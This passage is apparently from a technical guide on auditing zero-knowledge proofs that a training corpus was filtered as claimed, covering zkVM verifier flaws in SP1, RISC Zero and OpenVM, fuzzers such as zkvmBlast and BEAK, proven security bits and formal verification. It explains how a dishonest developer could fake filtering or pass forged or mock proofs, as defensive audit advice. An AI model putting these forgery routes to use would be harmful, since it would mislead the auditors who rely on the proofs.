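output c, R_in and R_out
```

The proof would be valid, because the program really does output those digests.

The auditor also needs to check the libraries the guest uses. The flaw that Chaliasos and Pham reported in OpenVM was in a guest library for pairings, a type of elliptic-curve calculation, rather than in the proof system. OSV's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026) rates its severity at 8.7 out of 10, and OpenVM fixed it in version 1.6.0. A text filter doesn't need pairings, but a guest might use them to check the signature on a randomness beacon's number. In that case the developer would have to rebuild the guest, publish a new identifier and prove the work again.

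### Compare the digests and their dates

The verifier confirms what the guest output but doesn't compare it with the values the developer published. The auditor does this by reading c, R_in and R_out from the proof, recomputing c from the manifest, and comparing all three with the dated, published values. If nobody checks c, the developer can run the real filter with an empty blocklist. It can also prove the filtering of a small, clean sample if nobody checks the roots, or of a copy that it cleaned after training if nobody checks the dates.

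The verifier must also check that the proof belongs to the stated outputs. EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026) describes a flaw in Scroll, a network built on Ethereum, that could have let an attacker reuse a valid proof with new public inputs. Scroll learned of the flaw on 3 November 2026, registered a repaired verifier a week later and said nobody had exploited it. In an audit, such a flaw would let a developer attach the root of an unfiltered corpus to the proof for a filtered one. As a basic test, the auditor can change one digit of R_out and confirm that the verifier rejects the proof.

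### Run a patched verifier

The auditor should download the verifier from the zkVM's developer, not from the company under audit. The auditor should also look up the verifier's version in the security advisories, because an outdated verifier may accept a forged proof.

SP1 had such a flaw in releases 6.0.0 to 6.8.0, including 6.2.3, the version in the earlier comparison of zkVMs. An SP1 proof contains arrays of numbers along with their dimensions. A dishonest prover could declare dimensions that didn't match the number of entries, so different stages of verification could work on inconsistent data and accept an invalid proof. According to EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026), Succinct published an advisory on 11 October 2026 and fixed the flaw in 6.8.1. The flaw affected unwrapped proofs, which an auditor would check to avoid relying on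 a setup ceremony, but not the verification of Groth16 and PLONK proofs.

The fix adds a check to the verifier, so the auditor can run the new version on the old proof. A flaw in the constraints is far more expensive to correct. Nobody can tell a genuine old proof from a forged one, so the developer has to pay to prove the work again.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | What to do about older proofs |
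|---|---|---|---|
| SP1 verifier accepts mismatched dimensions | 6.0.0–6.8.0 | 6.8.1 | check them again |
| SP1 recursion accepts a bad segment proof | 6.0.0–6.0.2 | 6.1.0 | redo the recursion |
| SP1 prover can learn a challenge too early | before 4.0.0 | 4.0.0 | prove again |
| RISC Zero prover can forge memory reads | before 3.0.5 | 3.0.5 | prove again |
| OpenVM pairing library | before 1.6.0 | 1.6.0 | prove again if the guest used it |

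SP1 4.0.0 fixed a flaw that let the prover learn a random number before settling on its claims. The verifier used that number to combine the claims into one value. Suppose the true claims are 5 and 7 and the number is 10. The combined value is 5 + 10 × 7 = 75. A prover who knows the number can claim 15 and 6 instead, since 15 + 10 × 6 is also 75.

Succinct said it would deprecate all earlier versions and freeze their verifiers, according to GitLab's advisory database. An auditor should therefore no longer accept a corpus proof made with SP1 3. A developer should keep the raw text, the configuration and the guest's source for as long as it may need to defend its claim.

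Fixes can also be wrong. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46723* (2025) describes an OpenVM fix in which a typo still allowed the highest part of the program counter 8 bits instead of 6. The auditor should look for later advisories even if an old audit report marks a problem as fixed.

### Check that the stages join

Each stage's output root must equal the next stage's input root, and the list of shard roots must be complete. Otherwise, the developer could produce a valid proof of exact deduplication on the whole crawl, add 100 million unfiltered pages, and then produce a valid proof of near-duplicate removal on the larger set.

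If a final guest joined the stages, the auditor must also rebuild that guest and compare the inner program identifiers with the published ones. The auditor must also confirm that the final proof covers the inner proofs, which a conditional RISC Zero proof or an SP1 proof in Core mode does not.

Recursion can have its own bugs. OSV's *GHSA-63x8-x938-vx33* (2026) describes how a dishonest prover could build a recursive SP1 proof from a segment proof that the ordinary verifier would reject. The auditor would see only the final proof, but a developer that had kept its segment proofs could let the auditor check them directly to show that it had not exploited the bug.

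### Rule out fake proofs

Proving is slow, so zkVMs have test modes that skip it. RISC Zero's development mode and SP1's mock prover run the guest and return its outputs with a placeholder instead of a proof. In RISC Zero, one environment variable turns this mode on, and a verifier running in the same mode accepts the placeholder.

If the auditor uses the developer's machine or scripts, a leftover test setting could let an entire corpus pass without any proof. The auditor should run the verifier on a clean machine, with the test mode compiled out if possible, and check that it rejects a placeholder proof.

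### Three kinds of zkVM bug

These five checks assume that the zkVM itself works. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* divides its possible failures into soundness, completeness and executor bugs.

A soundness bug lets a dishonest prover get a false statement accepted. RISC Zero's memory flaw let a prover choose the value that a load returned, using the self-cancelling records described earlier. When a filter reads its decision about a page back from memory, the prover could change "drop" to "keep", so the output would contain pages that the published code rejects. All five checks would pass, and the auditor would discover the fraud only by rerunning the code or looking at the pages.

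A completeness bug stops an honest prover from proving a correct run. One batch out of 25 million might contain a page that crashes the prover. Removing the page would produce an output root that doesn't match the published one, and changing the guest would change h. If the auditor treated a missing proof as a failure, an honest developer would look guilty. The parties can avoid this by agreeing in advance that the auditor will rerun any batch that can't be proved.

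An executor bug makes the guest run differently from the RISC-V specification before proving starts. For example, OpenVM rounded some addresses down to a multiple of four. If memory held the word "cares" starting at a multiple of four, loading four letters starting from the second would return "care" instead of "ares". OpenVM's prover rejected these runs, so the error couldn't produce a false proof. But a developer who ran the guest and left proving for later could publish wrong roots without noticing. Compilers normally avoid these misaligned loads, though hand-optimized string code may contain them.

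### What recent testing found

zkvmBlast is a fuzzer, a tool that generates large numbers of unusual inputs to expose bugs. It runs the same program on several zkVMs and on a reference simulator and looks for disagreements. In August 2026, zkSecurity reported seven new bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM: three completeness bugs and four executor bugs. One concerned register x0, which always holds zero in RISC-V. A processor discards any result sent there, but SP1 6.0.2 and Pico 1.3.0 could not prove a program that discarded a nonzero result. Succinct has fixed this in SP1.

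Comparing outputs doesn't reveal constraints that are too loose, because an honest prover still gets the right answer. BEAK, the fuzzer that Wen and colleagues presented in November 2026, looks for them by changing values in the trace and testing whether the constraints still hold. If they do, it makes a complete proof from the altered trace and runs the zkVM's real verifier on it. BEAK decides where to change the trace using 60 rules derived from the RISC-V specification and the structure of the proof systems.

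Wen and colleagues tested BEAK on 37 known bugs in six zkVMs. It found 25, compared with five for the best earlier tool. They also found 14 new bugs, all of which the developers have patched.

| zkVM | Known bugs found | New bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| SP1 | 2 of 9 | 0 |
| RISC Zero | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| OpenVM | 11 of 11 | 5 |
| Jolt | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| Pico | 1 of 2 | 6 |
| Nexus | 3 of 3 | 2 |

The zero for SP1 is weak evidence that it has no such bugs, since BEAK missed seven of the nine already known. The zero for Jolt is stronger evidence. The bugs BEAK missed either required changing several values at once or were in specialised parts such as SP1's recursion. BEAK also assumes that the underlying cryptographic proof system is sound, so it doesn't test for flaws like the one fixed in SP1 6.8.1.

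Three of the new bugs, in Pico, OpenVM and RISC Zero, allowed x0 to hold a nonzero value. Compilers use x0 whenever a program compares a number with zero, so a filter that checks whether a page has zero blocklist matches could get the wrong answer.

### Security bits

Even with no bugs, a false proof has a tiny chance of passing. Cryptographers measure this chance in bits. With 100 bits of security, a forger needs about 2^100 attempts. The Fiat–Shamir transformation lets the forger make these attempts privately, so nobody can limit their number. The table assumes 10^21 attempts per second, about the Bitcoin network's hash rate in 2025. Each attempt takes more work than a hash, so a real forger would need longer.

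| Security | Attempts | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 20 minutes |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 11 billion years |

The number of bits depends partly on how many of the prover's committed values the verifier opens. The prover writes out each polynomial's values at more points than necessary, say four times as many. A false list of values has to differ from every valid list in many places, and each random opening may hit one of them. With lists four times as long as necessary, mathematicians have proved security on the basis that a false list survives each opening with a probability of about 1/2. Many designers assumed a stronger result that would lower this to about 1/4. (In general, if a fraction ρ of the list would have been enough, the proven value is about √ρ and the assumed one about ρ.) For 50 openings:

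```
proven:        (1/2)^50  =  2^−50
conjectured:   (1/4)^50  =  2^−100
```

A system advertised at 100 bits of security could therefore have only 50 proven bits. Mohnblatt (2025) explains in *Proximity Gaps* that designers used this kind of conjecture to set the parameters of hash-based proofs. In November 2025, Crites and Stewart disproved the strongest versions in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*. Their result didn't produce a forged proof, but it removed the justification for some of the advertised bits. Kadianakis (2025) warns in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that a system advertised at 100 bits might have only 80.

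Jeronimo (2026), in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, has since proved a guarantee that comes within any fixed distance of the conjectured limit. However, it applies to prime fields, while many zkVMs draw their challenges from larger fields built on small primes. Jeronimo also doesn't claim constants good enough for practical use.

Security also falls when the verifier uses a random number to combine many lists into one. According to *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026), the proven error grows with the length of the lists, which often reduces the proven security by 20 to 30 bits. For a list of about a million values and a 128-bit field, the proven security of this step is 108 bits. The paper's alternative multiplies each value by α + βx, where α and β are random and x is the value's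 position, and reaches about 122 bits. A zkVM would have to change its protocol to benefit, and the whole system's security would still depend on the openings, the hash function and the Fiat–Shamir transformation.

### Ethereum's requirements

The Ethereum Foundation wants zkVMs to rely on proven bits of security, because a forged proof could let someone create money from nothing. Kadianakis set out three deadlines. By the end of February 2026, teams were to connect their systems to soundcalc, a tool that estimates security from the latest proven bounds and known attacks. By the end of May, they were to reach 100 proven bits with proofs of at most 600 kilobytes. By the end of 2026, they are to reach 128 proven bits with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes and give a formal argument that the recursion is sound.

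*zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) restated these deadlines in February and set out requirements for the documents teams must write about their designs. A search in December 2026 found no public list of which teams had met them.

In August the Ethereum Foundation also opened part of the mathematics to outsiders by launching a public contest, described in its *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026). Participants use AI agents to raise the proven security of one sample problem towards 128 bits, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies each entry.

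An auditor of training data can accept much larger proofs than Ethereum can. The developer can therefore get more bits of proven security by having the verifier open more values, though recursion then takes more computation. The auditor should ask for the proven security of every layer, because a forger only needs to fake one weak segment proof.

### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to rule out classes of bugs. The Ethereum Foundation's Verified zkEVM project aims for bug-free zkVMs by 2027. A typical theorem is that any values satisfying an instruction's constraints describe a correct execution of that instruction. Succinct and Nethermind have proved this for the RISC-V instructions in SP1 Hypercube.

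The theorem covers soundness, not completeness. According to zkSecurity, one bug was missed as a result. A jump to an odd address is valid in RISC-V, which clears the last bit of the address, but SP1 couldn't prove it. To rule out such bugs, researchers would also have to verify the much larger program that fills in the trace.

The theorem also doesn't cover every component that a proof passes through. The flaws in SP1 6's recursion and Rust verifier were outside the instruction constraints. An auditor told that a zkVM is formally verified should ask whether the verification covers the recursion, the precompiles and the verifier that the auditor will run.

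### The December 2026 cryptographic findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography.

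The statement therefore contains no specific reason to distrust SHA-256, hash-based proofs, or the elliptic curves behind Groth16, but also no explicit assurance that they are safe. An auditor has particular reason to ask about them if the company under audit is one of the two that know the methods.

A root published before an attack existed would be safer than a new one. To cheat with an old root, the developer would have to find a second corpus that matches it, which is harder than preparing two matching corpora in advance. As a precaution, the guest could output a second pair of roots made with an unrelated hash such as SHA-3.

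Jolt's new commitments are based on lattices. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm doesn't break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the group expects the attack to improve. The assessment doesn't settle whether Jolt's commitments are safe, because they may use different lattice problems and parameters.

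### One shared machine or many circuits

A zkVM is a large piece of software to trust. Code4rena's SP1 audit contest (2025) covered 42,043 lines of Rust and found one high-severity and seven medium-severity vulnerabilities. But many people have reason to look for the remaining ones. SP1 secures more than $5.5 billion for over 35 customers, according to Succinct figures cited by Wen and colleagues, and the researcher who found the 6.8.1 flaw reported it through a bug bounty. General-purpose tools also help. zkSecurity's AI auditor found the OpenVM pairing flaw in a scan of about nine and a half hours, after simpler setups with general AI models had found nothing exploitable.

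A custom circuit for language identification would get much less scrutiny than a zkVM. One or two firms might audit it, but fuzzers such as zkvmBlast and BEAK would have to be modified to test it because they check the execution of RISC-V programs against a RISC-V reference. If the pipeline had separate circuits for language identification, MinHash and repeated passages, a soundness bug in any of them could invalidate the overall claim. If the developer used a zkVM for the other steps, the auditor would have to trust both the zkVM and the custom circuit.

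One advantage of small circuits is that automated tools can sometimes analyze them. Wen and colleagues note that some of these tools can handle systems of thousands of constraints, far fewer than a production zkVM has. A circuit that adds one row of a language model's table might be small enough, but one for a whole classifier might be too large. For preprocessing, the safer choice is usually the shared zkVM with a few small, stable precompiles.

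The auditor can rely less on one zkVM by asking the developer to prove a few thousand random batches in a second one, which would take little computation compared with proving the whole pipeline. A developer would then need an exploitable bug in both systems to forge 1% of the batches without being caught. RISC Zero and SP1 make a better pair than SP1 and OpenVM, because the versions of SP1 and OpenVM that Wen and colleagues tested both use the Plonky3 library. Even separate codebases can share mistakes, as the x0 bugs show, so an auditor who can see the data should also rerun some of the batches.
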